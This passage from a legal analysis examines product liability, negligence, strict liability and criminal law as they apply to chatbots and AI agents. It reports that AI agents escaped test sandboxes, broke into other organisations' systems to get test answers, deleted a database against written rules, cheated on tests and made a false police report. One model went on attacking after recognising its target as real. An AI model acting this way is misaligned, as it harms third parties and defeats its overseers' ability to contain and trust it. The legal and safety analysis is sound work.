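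The parties announced a settlement on 7 January 2026 and kept most of its terms private. No jury decided whether Character.AI was defective, and no appeal court reviewed Conway's distinction. Other judges may follow the distinction but don't have to.

The distinction is hard to apply to a chatbot because a complaint about its design is often a complaint about what it will say. It should be easier to apply to AI agents, since logging in to an account or placing an order does not express an idea. The lie to the supplier consisted of words, but the First Amendment generally does not protect fraud.

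Whether an AI agent is a product or a service may be a harder question. Gabison and Xian observe that software has features of both, and that AI agents move closer to services as they become more autonomous. That would matter because people who sue over a service usually have to prove negligence. But autonomy seems the wrong test, because strict liability makes most sense when one company designs something that many people use but cannot inspect. A subscription AI agent fits that description however independently it works. A consultancy that builds and runs an AI agent for a single client looks much more like a service provider.

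### The suits over ChatGPT users' deaths

The next rulings may come from the suits against OpenAI. In August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide, sued the company in San Francisco for wrongful death, strict product liability and negligence. According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025), they allege that OpenAI had technology to block requests for copyrighted material and chose not to use it in conversations about self-harm. In effect, they claim that OpenAI already had a safer design available.

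OpenAI answered that ChatGPT did not cause Raine's death. It said the chatbot had directed him to seek help more than 100 times, and that by his own account he had shown signs of risk for several years before using it (Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025)). So even if a jury finds a defect, the parents will have to prove that the defect was a substantial cause of his death.

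Seven more suits followed in November 2025, on behalf of six adults and one teenager. Fortune (2025) reported that four of the seven had died by suicide. The suits allege that OpenAI released its GPT-4o model despite internal warnings that it flattered and manipulated users. In one, Zane Shamblin's parents allege that ChatGPT displayed a message about passing him to a human but did not connect him to anyone, according to McGuireWoods (2025). A false message like this is easier to present as a defect than the tone of a whole conversation, because the company could have left the message out.

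In February 2026 the San Francisco court consolidated twelve product liability cases against OpenAI, according to National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026). By a hearing on 24 July there were about two dozen cases, and the plaintiffs' lawyers expected 50 or more, according to Swift's *OpenAI, Microsoft chatbot harm claims multiply as Calif. judge maps path forward* (2026). The judge was only beginning to plan litigation that could last for years. Tech Justice Law (2026), which represents some of the families, filed three more suits in October.

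In a related federal case, the estate of Stein-Erik Soelberg, who killed his mother and then himself, claims that ChatGPT contributed to his suicide. A separate state suit concerns his mother's death, and OpenAI asked the federal judge to pause or dismiss the estate's case because the two overlap. The judge refused in April 2026, according to Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026).

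### Strangers, lost money and misuse

The rival and the supplier should not lose their claims merely because they never bought the AI agent. Benavides and Angulo had not bought a Tesla either. Marquette University Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects* describes theirs as the first Autopilot case with a third-party victim. Bloom noted that Florida courts regularly let bystanders sue even over a maker's failure to warn its customers.

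A stranger's claim is harder when another person deliberately causes the harm. The widow of Tiru Chabba, a victim of the April 2025 shooting at Florida State University, sued OpenAI in May 2026. She alleges that ChatGPT encouraged the gunman's delusions and helped him plan the shooting, and that the product should have alerted a human to the danger. OpenAI asked the court to dismiss the suit, saying it could not have known what he planned and had no duty to warn (Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*).

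A bigger obstacle for the people who dealt with the shop is that most US states do not allow product liability claims for purely financial losses, meaning losses that do not result from injury to a person or damage to property other than the product. Courts leave such losses mainly to contract law. The supplier lost only a price difference, and the shop itself lost only money on an order it did not want. The rival would have a claim if the intrusion had damaged its equipment, and perhaps if it had destroyed data, but probably not for the cost of investigating a login that changed nothing. Many of the mistakes an AI agent makes in business will therefore fall outside product liability, even if the agent was defective.

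A customer's misuse does not necessarily clear the manufacturer. Tesla argued that McGee was the only cause of the crash because he had looked away and was pressing the accelerator, which overrode the cruise control. Bloom let the jury decide, because an accident can have several causes and there was evidence that Autopilot's design made drivers complacent. An AI agent's developer can likewise expect some customers to give vague instructions and stop checking the agent's work. The developer would have a better defence against a customer who had deliberately disabled the agent's safeguards.

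Claimants must also show that the defect existed when the product left the maker. This is harder with an AI agent, which may keep notes about its user, acquire new tools and receive a new model after it is sold. If the shop's agent had learned from months of haggling that lying brings discounts, the developer could argue that the agent was not defective when sold. The argument is weaker when the agent runs on the developer's own servers, because the product has never really left the developer's control. US courts have not settled on a general answer.

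### The EU's new directive

Under the European Union's Directive 2024/2853, software is a product whether customers install it or use it online, and the developer of an AI system is a manufacturer. Free and open-source software is exempt if nobody supplies it in the course of business. The directive replaces the 1985 product liability directive and covers products that companies place on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026.

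Information is still not a product under the directive, so European courts may face a version of the problem in *Garcia*. In 2021 the EU's Court of Justice held that bad advice in a column did not make an Austrian newspaper a defective product. The column had advised readers to leave grated horseradish on the skin for two to five hours, when the writer meant minutes. A chatbot that gave the same advice might be treated differently, because its maker designed the system that produced the advice, but the directive does not settle the question.

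A product is defective under the directive if it lacks the safety that a person is entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts must consider, among other things, how people can be expected to use the product and the effect of its ability to keep learning after sale. The preamble states that a maker whose product can develop unexpected behaviour "should remain liable for behaviour that causes harm". The developer of the shop's AI agent therefore could not easily avoid liability by arguing that the agent had learned to lie on its own.

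A maker can normally defend itself by showing that the defect probably did not exist when the product went on sale. It loses this defence if the defect comes from software, an update or a missing safety update that was within its control. A company that hosts an AI agent and can change it at any time has that control throughout the agent's life. If an update or continued learning changes a product substantially, the result legally counts as a new product, so the new rules may cover some older AI agents.

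The directive also makes defects easier to prove. Once a claimant presents a plausible case, a court can order the maker to disclose relevant evidence, and it must presume a defect if the maker does not comply. The court must also presume a defect if the product broke mandatory safety rules meant to prevent that kind of harm, or obviously malfunctioned in ordinary use. Where technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, a claimant who shows that a defect is likely can have the court presume one. The maker can rebut any of these presumptions.

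Such rules would have helped the plaintiffs in *Benavides*. According to Electrek, Tesla denied to the plaintiffs that certain data from the crash existed, but an outside researcher managed to retrieve them, and in October 2025 the judge sanctioned the company for deliberate misconduct. Under the directive, a maker must also compensate an injured person in full even if someone else's conduct contributed, and can then seek a share from that other person. Tesla would have owed the whole $129 million and would have had to pursue McGee for his 67%, although most European courts would not have added punitive damages.

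The directive covers death, personal injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property, and the loss or corruption of data. Only human beings can claim, and they cannot claim for property used exclusively for work or for data used for professional purposes. The directive does not cover financial loss without one of these harms. It could therefore help the parents of a teenager who died, but not the shopkeeper's rival.

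Member states have until 9 December 2026 to write the directive into national law, and they have little freedom to change its substance. Germany's cabinet approved an implementing bill in December 2025. The directive normally excuses the maker for defects that nobody could have discovered with the scientific knowledge of the time, but a country can remove this defence. Even where it remains, AI developers will find it hard to use for problems such as deception, because researchers have already published a good deal about them.

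### Two proposals

A companion directive on AI liability, which the European Commission proposed in 2022 for claims based on fault, would have helped people with other kinds of loss. It would have let courts order disclosure of evidence about high-risk AI systems and, under certain conditions, presume that a defendant's fault had caused what the system did. Because it relied on national fault law, it could have covered purely financial loss where a country's courts already allowed such claims. In February 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it foresaw no agreement, and it did so later that year. A European in the rival's position must now rely on national law without the directive's help.

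In the United States, Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced the AI LEAD Act in September 2025. The bill would define AI systems as products and let people sue developers in federal court for defective design, inadequate warnings and broken promises about the product. A deployer could also be liable if it substantially changed the system or deliberately misused it. The bill's definition of harm includes financial injury, so the supplier who gave the shop a discount might have a claim that state product liability law would not allow. The Senate referred the bill to its Judiciary Committee, and Congress has not passed it. The bill will lapse if it has not passed when the current Congress ends in early January 2027.

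### Harm before anything is sold

All these rules apply to products that a company has supplied to someone. Suppose the developer was testing a new model on its own computers, and the model escaped the test environment and broke into the rival's server. US courts impose strict product liability on companies that sell or otherwise distribute products, and the developer had done neither. The EU directive expressly excuses a maker that has not placed the product on the market or put it into service. Putting a product into service means supplying it for use, and a company that runs its own model in a test has not supplied it.

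The rival might argue that the model was effectively in service because the developer's own staff were already using it for their daily work. Even then, the tests for a defect would be awkward to apply. No consumer had any expectations of the model, and the developer may have been running the test to find out whether it was dangerous. The safer design the rival would have wanted is a better barrier around the experiment, which was never for sale. The July 2026 hacking incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face made this a practical question. The rival's complaint would be that the developer ran its experiment carelessly, which is a claim in negligence.

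## Who must pay when an AI agent does harm that nobody instructed?

Negligence covers conduct that product liability does not, including an experiment that goes wrong before the developer has sold anything. The claimant must show that someone took too little care and that this caused the harm, but need not show that anyone intended it. In 2026, lawyers had several real cases involving AI agents to argue about, some from tests inside AI companies and some from ordinary use.

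### The incidents of 2026

In April a coding agent deleted the database of a company called PocketOS. The agent broke its written rules but used only access it already had, like an employee with a key to a room the staff handbook tells him not to enter.

In July, AI agents from OpenAI got into Hugging Face's systems. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) recounts that OpenAI was testing how well two of its models, one of them unreleased, could attack computer systems. The researchers had turned off the filters that normally block high-risk hacking and confined the models to a sandbox, an isolated computing environment without internet access. The agents got out and entered Hugging Face's systems to get the answers to the test. The attack lasted about two and a half days and involved hundreds of agents, according to the California Attorney General's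 *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*.

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to check its own tests. In *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), Anthropic reports that it reviewed 141,006 test runs in which a model could have reached the internet and found three incidents, across six runs, in which a model gained unauthorised access to a real organisation's systems. The instructions wrongly told the models that they were in a simulation with no internet access, because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the contractor that supplied the test environment. One model carried on after identifying the target as real in its written reasoning. Another put harmful software on a public site, where 15 real systems ran it within about an hour. The newest of the three models stopped when the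 evidence showed that its target was real.

More cases came to light in the autumn. Four nonprofits list several in the Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law*, including an OpenAI agent's attempt to hack the University of New Mexico's digital library, another's unauthorised access to an Australian government healthcare database, and an Anthropic model's false report to the Philadelphia police.

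Some incidents happened outside the laboratory. Axios describes an Australian who asked his AI agent to get him into a sold-out fitness class. The agent allegedly hacked the booking system and bumped another customer.

### How Hugging Face could sue for negligence

Hugging Face could bring the most obvious claim but has not sued. Tyler Whitmer, the founder of the nonprofit Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), told WIRED that there were "structural reasons" for the company's inaction, according to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026). Hugging Face's claim is still worth analyzing because the incident is better documented than most and the next victim may be more willing to sue.

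Hugging Face would first have to show that OpenAI owed it a duty of care, although the two companies had no contract covering the tests. That should not be difficult in California, where Section 1714 of the Civil Code makes everyone responsible for injuries they cause through a lack of ordinary care. Courts make exceptions only where public policy clearly supports them.

The instrument view helps the claimant here. US law seldom requires one person to stop another from harming a stranger, which is why OpenAI can argue that it had no duty to warn anyone about the Florida State University gunman. If the law treated AI agents as persons, OpenAI might make the same argument about them. But legally the agents were OpenAI's own equipment, running on its computers in its experiment, so the company created the danger itself.

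OpenAI breached any duty of care it owed if it failed to take reasonable care. Under Judge Learned Hand's 1947 formula, a reasonable person takes a precaution when it costs less than the harm it would prevent, multiplied by the probability of that harm. According to LASST's chronology, as Bot Mutiny summarises it, agents had reached the internet by 26 May and seized control of an internal system on 26 June. OpenAI took that system offline on 5 July and resumed the tests on 7 July. The intrusion into Hugging Face followed on 10 and 11 July. Delaying the tests by a few more weeks would probably have cost OpenAI much less than a hundred-strong engineering team would spend cleaning up after an attack of this size.

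OpenAI could reply that it had isolated the models and that they escaped by exploiting a flaw nobody had known about. Reasonable care doesn't normally require a company to guard against unknown flaws. But California alleges that OpenAI knew its models could find such flaws. If so, the defence is weaker, because a company testing such models needs safeguards beyond good isolation.

Industry practice would not settle the matter either. METR has told Congress that many leading AI companies rely mainly on other AI systems to monitor the models they test, or on written instructions to restrain them, according to CyberScoop's *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (2026). In the *T.J. Hooper* case of 1932, Judge Learned Hand held tugboat owners liable for going to sea without radios that could have warned them of a storm, although few tugs carried them, because a whole industry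 can be careless. A company's breach of its own safety policy, which California also alleges, is useful evidence of carelessness but does not prove it.

Courts may be able to establish fault without records from inside the model. Anat Lior told Axios that they "need not always pierce the black box". If a self-driving car runs a red light, for instance, a court may infer fault from that alone. Hugging Face could similarly argue that hacking tests do not normally reach a third party's servers unless someone has been careless.

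### Must anyone have expected this particular attack?

OpenAI would probably focus on foreseeability. Arnold and Llerena write that it is hard to imagine that OpenAI expected its agents to escape or to plan such an elaborate attack. California alleges that the attack was "entirely foreseeable". Both could be true, because foreseeability in negligence requires only that the defendant could have foreseen the general kind of harm.

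Lawyers often illustrate the rule with a man who hands a loaded gun to a child. He is liable if the child shoots someone, however odd the sequence of events, because the risk of a shooting is what made it careless to hand over the gun. He is not liable for that carelessness if the child drops the gun on somebody's toe. The outcome can therefore depend on how the court describes the harm. Few people would have predicted that hundreds of agents would cooperate to steal the answers to an examination, but many could have predicted that a model might hack somebody while its hacking skills were being tested with its safeguards off. A court should prefer the second description because the sandbox was there to contain that danger.

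There was also evidence that models would break the rules of a test. A few months before the attack, METR reported that AI models "routinely attempted to cheat" on its hardest tasks, according to Arnold and Llerena. One model that was supposed to update a web application took a screenshot of a fake version instead. This shows that a developer could not assume that a model would look for the answer only where it was told to, even though cheating on a test is very different from breaking into another company and some observers had dismissed the cheating as an artefact of contrived tests.

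If LASST has the dates right, OpenAI's own tests are stronger evidence than a published report, because the company's agents had already reached the internet and taken control of an internal system before the attack.

### Causation and the cost of the clean-up

The claimant must also prove that more care would have prevented the harm, and that depends on which precaution was missing. According to OpenAI's technical report, quoted by LASST, the agents went from a first foothold to administrator-level access across several parts of Hugging Face's systems in "under 13 hours". If the only fault was that nobody read the logs until the next morning, OpenAI could argue that the damage would already have been done. A person watching in real time might have stopped it, and keeping the tests switched off after 5 July would have.

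Even if Hugging Face proved all of this, it might struggle to recover its money. According to an AI-written summary of the state's complaint in *California sued OpenAI* (Hetzscholdt, 2026), the clean-up took the company's entire security team two weeks. Courts usually do not award damages in negligence for purely financial loss, and the same rule is also an obstacle to many product liability claims. In 2019 the California Supreme Court applied it to reject claims by businesses that lost income when a gas storage site near Los Angeles leaked for months.

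Hugging Face is better placed than those businesses, because the agents entered its own systems. It could argue that a server an intruder has controlled is damaged property until someone has checked or rebuilt it. *Intel v. Hamidi* (2003) is a precedent against that argument. The same court held that a former employee who sent unwanted e-mails to thousands of Intel staff had not trespassed on its computers, because the e-mails had wasted employees' time but had not harmed the machines. The comparison is imperfect, since the agents did much more than send e-mails, but the loss in both cases was largely staff time.

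California's computer crime statute would cover this loss, because it lets the owner of a computer system recover the reasonable cost of checking what an intruder altered. But the defendant must have acted knowingly, and a company that was only careless has not. Hugging Face would therefore have to choose between a claim that fits OpenAI's state of mind and one that covers Hugging Face's losses, or plead both in case one fails.

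### "The AI did it"

California Civil Code section 1714.46, which lawyers often call AB 316 after the bill that created it, bars a defendant who "developed, modified, or used" AI from pleading that the AI autonomously caused the plaintiff's harm. The defendant may still raise any other defence, including evidence about causation and foreseeability, and evidence that another "person or entity" was at fault.

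The section changes less than it seems to, because courts rarely accepted this excuse before. Air Canada tried a similar one in British Columbia and lost. The section also creates no new duty or right to sue.

It does close off one line of defence. In negligence, a later deliberate act by someone else can break the chain of causation. If a burglar uses a ladder that a painter carelessly left out, the painter can argue that the burglar alone is to blame. A developer might have argued that its AI agent's act broke the chain in the same way, but the section bars that argument. A jury also cannot reduce what the humans and companies pay by assigning part of the blame to the agent, because an AI agent is neither a person nor an entity.

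A developer may not tell the jury that the agent, and not the company, caused the harm, but it may still argue that no reasonable company could have expected an agent to do such a thing. Much of the same evidence supports both arguments, so the parties will dispute which one a witness is making, and a judge will have to decide. The foreseeability argument gets weaker as agents misbehave more often and companies publish more about it.

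The section applies to users as well as developers. If the man who wanted a place in the fitness class had used his software in California, he could not blame the software, but he could argue that nobody would expect an agent to hack a gym.

Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the federal consumer protection agency, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), has objected on similar grounds to describing tools as people. According to Bot Mutiny, the FTC confirmed in September that it was investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies over possible harm to consumers. The choice of words matters in court. California's lawyers write of "OpenAI's attack on Hugging Face" and mock the company for evoking science-fiction fantasies of "rogue" systems. A defendant that says its agent went rogue is seeking sympathy with an argument that the Civil Code no longer allows.

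### Sharing the blame among several companies

Under negligence law, a court can consider separately what the developer, the application maker, the deployer and any testing contractor did. Each is liable only for its own carelessness, unless a rule such as vicarious liability makes it liable for another's.

Liability for the PocketOS deletion depends mostly on the agent's access. PocketOS was both the deployer and the victim, so a defendant would argue that the company was itself careless to let a coding agent delete its live data and to keep no copy out of the agent's reach. In California, that would reduce the damages in proportion to PocketOS's share of the fault. PocketOS could answer that the coding tool's maker should have required a person to confirm any irreversible deletion, and that the written rules show somebody had thought about the danger. Plain-language rules are a weak safeguard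 when the software does not reliably follow them. The developer of the underlying model is further removed, but a claimant might ask why the model breaks explicit rules and whether the developer warned customers about this.

PocketOS also has contracts with its suppliers, and such contracts commonly limit how much the supplier must pay. Those limits would not bind PocketOS's own customers if the deletion harmed them, but the rule on financial loss would apply to their claims.

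Anthropic's incidents raise the question of how a developer and its contractor, here Irregular, share liability. Anthropic writes that neither company knew the test machines had live internet access, and that both could have checked every connection beforehand, watched the logs in real time, or reviewed the transcripts more thoroughly. It says it is approaching the fixes as if it alone were responsible, but this has little legal effect, since Anthropic could still ask a jury to put part of the blame on Irregular.

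This might not matter much to the three organisations. California makes each wrongdoer liable for all of a victim's financial loss, so a victim with a valid claim could collect the full amount from Anthropic, leaving the wrongdoers to settle up between themselves. The state divides compensation for pain and distress according to fault. Clients are also generally not liable for harm done by an independent contractor, but an old exception covers work that is dangerous unless someone takes special precautions, such as demolition. A hacking test on a machine connected to the internet seems a fair candidate for that exception.

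Anthropic regards the same incidents as closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the model's values, because the instructions were false and the task was to break in. This matters for deciding who was careless. Irregular shares the blame if the environment was at fault, but if the model was at fault, Irregular can say it expected the model to stop when it came across a real company. Irregular's best evidence is the model that carried on after identifying its target as real. Another model stopped, which shows that stopping was possible.

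The user is usually the hardest to blame. A shopkeeper who uses an agent did not train it, test it or build its tools, and a court would compare the shopkeeper with an ordinary person, not an engineer. But ordinary people learn about risks from the news. After a year of reports about agents entering other people's systems, a user who gives an agent free access to the web and no instructions about passwords will find it harder to claim that they never thought of the risk.

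### Three lawsuits that do not ask for compensation

On 29 September 2026, LASST sued OpenAI in San Francisco over the July attack. Hugging Face owned the attacked systems, so LASST could not simply bring Hugging Face's claim. It sued instead under California's Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unlawful and unfair business practices and lets a claimant rely on a breach of almost any other law. A private claimant under this law must have lost money or property. LASST alleges that its staff spent dozens of hours briefing regulators and the public about the attack instead of working on other projects. That may be enough, because in 2023 the California Supreme Court accepted a similar argument from the state's medical association against the insurer Aetna.

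LASST accuses OpenAI of breaking the computer crime statute, so LASST must show knowledge. Lotz (2026) reports in *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack* that LASST alleges both that the agents "knowingly" entered Hugging Face's systems and that OpenAI's employees or officers caused the access with actual knowledge or wilful blindness. To support the first allegation, LASST quotes METR's finding that some of the agents had described their conduct in their written reasoning as "out of scope and unethical".

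The allegation about the agents is hard to reconcile with the instrument view, because a company knows what its people know, and an agent's reasoning is a record on a server that nobody may have read. That record would be more useful as evidence of carelessness, since it shows what a person would have learned by reading it. The allegation about employees follows established law, but LASST will have to show that somebody at OpenAI suspected a break-in and chose not to investigate.

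LASST seeks an injunction, not damages. The injunction would forbid OpenAI from knowingly accessing other people's computers without authorisation, directly or through AI agents, and from unfair practices that threaten serious harm to the public. The ban on knowing access might not have prevented the July attack, if OpenAI is right that it learned of the attack from Hugging Face. The ban on unfair practices could cover how OpenAI runs its tests, though a judge may find it too vague to enforce. OpenAI calls the suit "completely without merit".

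LASST's founder is also one of the lawyers in the nonprofits' suit of 12 November, which uses the same statute against Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX. The claimants are the Irreplaceable Education Fund, Public Citizen, the Heat Initiative and the Alliance for Secure AI. They argue that the companies know they cannot reliably control their systems, and they want a court order rather than money. Much of their evidence consists of the companies' own warnings, such as Anthropic chief executive Dario Amodei's estimate of a roughly 25% chance that the future of AI will go "really, really badly". These warnings show that the companies knew of a general risk, but it is much less clear that they show each company is running an unlawful business today. A judge may also hesitate to supervise a whole industry based on one statute.

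California's own suit is narrower and stronger. In *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026), Attorney General Rob Bonta accuses OpenAI of misleading and endangering the public by developing and testing advanced models without adequate safeguards. CyberScoop reported the suit on 16 November. As attorney general, Bonta does not have to show that he lost money. The suit seeks civil penalties under the Unfair Competition Law and also alleges a public nuisance, meaning an unreasonable interference with a right shared by the whole public. A court can order the defendant to remedy a public nuisance. California courts have applied this doctrine to companies that promoted lead paint for use in homes.

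The state alleges that OpenAI told customers it tested its models in secure environments under constant oversight, but missed or ignored signs that agents had escaped. It also alleges that OpenAI has admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. Those incidents did not necessarily involve a break-in or any damage. OpenAI has not yet answered these allegations in court, and neither the state nor the nonprofits have proved their claims.

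Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, asked a court on 28 September to stop OpenAI from developing models without independent oversight, in a suit the state began in June. More than a dozen state attorneys general had already asked the company to preserve documents about the July attack, Axios reports.

Public authorities can demand information, a power that private victims often lack. Bonta complains that OpenAI answered his subpoenas with "self-serving blog posts" and redacted letters. A private victim may not even know that an incident occurred. Neither of the two organisations that Anthropic first managed to reach had noticed the intrusion. Arnold and Llerena doubt that the July attack had to be reported under the laws of California, New York or Illinois. Three of the four kinds of reportable incident in those laws require actual harm, such as bodily injury, and the fourth requires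 both deception by the model and a materially increased risk of catastrophe.

### Is testing or running AI agents abnormally dangerous?

Strict liability would make these arguments about care unnecessary. The law already imposes it for abnormally dangerous activities such as blasting. Gabriel Weil has argued that courts should extend the category to training and deploying advanced AI systems. Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, told Axios that courts are unlikely to do that under current law, at least if they see AI as socially useful.

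Courts in California and many other states weigh six factors from the *Restatement (Second) of Torts*. The first is whether the activity carries a high degree of risk. The risk of the whole testing programme is a more relevant measure than the risk of a single run, because the developer chooses how many runs to make. At a rate of three incidents in 141,006 runs, or one in every 47,000, a company that makes hundreds of thousands of runs a year should expect several incidents. OpenAI's admitted losses of control suggest that the programme-wide risk is considerable, though most of them may have harmed nobody.

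Courts also consider how serious the harm is likely to be. The nonprofits can quote the developers' own statements about catastrophe, but the harm from the July attack was modest. Arnold and Llerena describe limited monetary harm and no physical injury. Strict liability also covers only the kind of harm that makes the activity abnormally dangerous, and it traditionally protects people, land and physical belongings. A court might apply strict liability to an AI-driven attack on a hospital and still require Hugging Face to prove negligence to recover its clean-up costs.

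The most important factor is whether reasonable care can remove the risk. If it can, negligence liability gives companies enough reason to be careful, and courts see no need for a stricter rule. In the leading example, *Indiana Harbor Belt Railroad v. American Cyanamid* (1990), a toxic chemical leaked from a railway tank car near Chicago. Judge Richard Posner refused to hold the shipper strictly liable because the leak came from carelessness with the car, not from anything unavoidable about the chemical.

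The claimants in the current suits disagree on this point, or at least need to be careful what they prove. California says that the July attack was the predictable result of a flawed test environment and poor oversight. If so, a better environment would have prevented it and Posner's reasoning applies. The nonprofits say that nobody knows how to control these systems, which supports strict liability but weakens a negligence claim, since no one can be blamed for failing to do the impossible. Anthropic's account favours the state's version, because it suggests that simple fixes, such as telling a model which systems were off limits, might have been enough. That is plausible for containment but less so for the models' behaviour once they are at large, which no amount of care has yet made reliable.

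Common usage weighs against strict liability for most AI agents. People do not expect strict liability for things that nearly everyone does, such as driving, and millions of people now use AI agents. But very few organisations run unreleased models on hacking tasks with the safeguards turned off, so a claimant should define the activity as narrowly as possible.

The remaining factors are the activity's location and its value. Blasting in a desert is less dangerous than blasting in a city, and the nearest equivalent for software is whether the test machine is connected to the outside world. On value, developers have a strong argument, since they run these tests to find out what a model can do before the public gets it. Strict liability for testing might lead a company to test less and release the model anyway. But strict liability would not forbid the tests. It would make the developer pay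 for strangers' losses, and a developer that already had to pay for harm its models did after release would still have good reason to test them. The newer *Restatement (Third) of Torts* leaves out both factors. Its definition depends on whether the activity creates a foreseeable and highly significant risk of physical harm even when everyone takes reasonable care, and whether it is in common usage.

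On the present evidence, a court could reasonably apply strict liability to the July tests only if it concluded that no sandbox could reliably hold such models. If developers improve their precautions and agents still escape, that conclusion will be much easier to reach.

### Tigers, dogs and straying cattle

The rules on liability for animals are an attractive model for AI agents because an animal also acts on its own and cannot be sued. Courts can hold a tiger's keeper liable for a bite without deciding whether the tiger meant to bite.

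Some liability rules suit AI agents better than others. The keeper of a wild animal is strictly liable because the whole species is dangerous. AI models vary too much for a rule that treats them all as dangerous. In Anthropic's tests, one model continued its attack on a real company and another stopped, and a shopping assistant with no access to passwords has little in common with either.

For domestic animals such as dogs, the traditional rule imposes strict liability only if the keeper knew or had reason to know that the specific animal was abnormally dangerous. That rule would suit AI agents better, because it depends on what the developer had learned about a particular model. Under it, OpenAI might have escaped strict liability the first time its agents left their environment but faced it for every later attack. However, a developer that never looked for dangerous tendencies would be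 less likely to face strict liability than one that tested thoroughly and recorded the results, so a court would have to rely heavily on what the developer had reason to know.

The closest parallel to the July attack may be straying livestock. Under the traditional rule, a farmer whose cattle wander onto a neighbour's land pays for the crops they trample, however good the fence was. The rule applies even though farming is not considered abnormally dangerous, so extending it to AI would not require deciding whether AI is a menace. It makes the owner of the herd bear the cost of keeping it in. Many western US states historically expected neighbours to fence cattle out instead, because open grazing was valuable there. LASST accuses OpenAI of wanting the same arrangement for AI. Lotz links LASST's complaint about "externalizing the harms" to a letter in which OpenAI and other technology leaders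 urged organisations to make cyber defence a priority.

The livestock rule covers physical damage, so a court would have to decide whether compromising a server counts. The rule also depends on who keeps the animals. In the tests, the keeper is fairly easy to identify, since OpenAI ran its own agents and Anthropic ran its models with Irregular. For the shop's AI agent, the keeper might be the shopkeeper who set it to work or the company whose servers it runs on. A legislature applying the rule to AI agents would have to name one of them, or both.

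## Can anyone be guilty of a crime that an AI agent commits unasked?

In a negligence case, a court asks what a sensible company would have done about its AI agents, but a criminal court usually has to find out what particular people knew and wanted. In July 2026, OpenAI's AI agents broke into Hugging Face to steal the answers to a test, though no one had told them to. If an OpenAI employee had done this, prosecutors would have had an ordinary hacking case. Because the agents did it unasked, lawyers disagree about whether anyone committed a crime.

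### The act and the state of mind

The American Law Institute's Model Penal Code (1962), on which many US states have drawn, defines four levels of guilty states of mind. Suppose a man throws a brick off a roof and it hits somebody. He acted purposely if he wanted to hit that person. He acted knowingly if he only wanted to get rid of the brick but knew the street was too crowded for it to miss everyone. He was reckless if he saw a few people below and threw it anyway, and negligent if he never looked down. For recklessness and negligence, the risk must be substantial and unjustifiable, and ignoring it must be a gross departure from reasonable conduct, so criminal negligence is more serious than civil negligence.

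A crime can require one state of mind for one element and a lower one for another. When a statute names no state of mind, the Code requires at least recklessness.

### When a person means the result

The instrument view works well in criminal law when somebody wants the crime to happen. A man who sends a five-year-old into a shop to take a watch is guilty of theft, while the child, whom lawyers call an innocent agent, is guilty of nothing. Under the Model Penal Code, a person is responsible for the conduct of an "innocent or irresponsible person" whom he causes to act, provided that he has the state of mind the offence requires. Someone who trains a dog to snatch handbags is guilty for a simpler reason, because the dog is not a person and the law treats it much like a tool.

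The law firm Alston & Bird, in *Autonomous Hacking* (2026), expects courts to treat an AI agent as a tool when its user deliberately tells it to break into a system. Prosecutors still have to prove what the user intended, and the software's design can be their best evidence.

*USA v. Michael Coscia* (Ripple, 2017), a federal appeal decision, describes a trader in commodity futures, which are contracts to buy or sell at a set price on a later date. For about ten weeks in 2011, Coscia ran programs that placed a small order he wanted filled and then much larger orders on the other side of the market. The large orders made the price look as if it was about to move. Other traders' software reacted, the small order went through at a better price, and the program cancelled the large ones. A round of buying and selling took about two-thirds of a second. Coscia repeated it tens of thousands of times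 and made $1.4 million.

Congress had made this practice, called spoofing, a crime in 2010. The offence is placing an order while intending to cancel it before anyone accepts it, and CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Cleary Gottlieb Discusses Federal Spoofing Conviction* (2017) describes Coscia as the first trader convicted of it. Coscia argued that the orders were real and that anyone could have traded on them. But the programmer who wrote the software testified that Coscia had asked for something that would act "like a decoy". The program cancelled the large orders after a few milliseconds, when somebody filled part of one, or once the small order had gone through. On the Chicago exchange, other traders filled 35.61% of the small orders and 0.08% of the large ones. The appeal judges upheld the conviction and his three-year prison sentence.

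Coscia could not have considered each of more than 450,000 large orders individually, but the court did not require him to, because he had decided beforehand what would happen to all of them.

Now suppose a trader tells an AI agent to make money in copper futures, and the agent discovers the same trick on its own. The jury would have no request for a decoy and no cancellation rules to examine, only a trading record that looks like Coscia's. That record would show what the software did but not what the trader intended. However, a trader who read the record, understood where the profits came from and left the agent running would look much more like Coscia from then on.

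### Hacking law requires someone to mean to get in

The federal hacking offences are in § 1030 of the U.S. Code's *Title 18—Crimes and Criminal Procedure*. Those closest to the July intrusions require one state of mind for entering a computer and another for damaging it.

| Offence | State of mind about getting in | State of mind about the damage |
|---|---|---|
| § 1030(a)(2): obtaining information | Intention | No damage required |
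| § 1030(a)(5)(A): sending harmful code or commands | No entry required, but the sender must know of the sending | Intention |
| § 1030(a)(5)(B): reckless damage | Intention | Recklessness |
| § 1030(a)(5)(C): damage and loss | Intention | None required |

OpenAI's agents obtained information, and their entry impaired Hugging Face's systems badly enough to require a long clean-up. The difficulty is in the middle column, because nobody at OpenAI is known to have wanted the agents to enter Hugging Face's computers, and OpenAI had tried to keep them off the internet.

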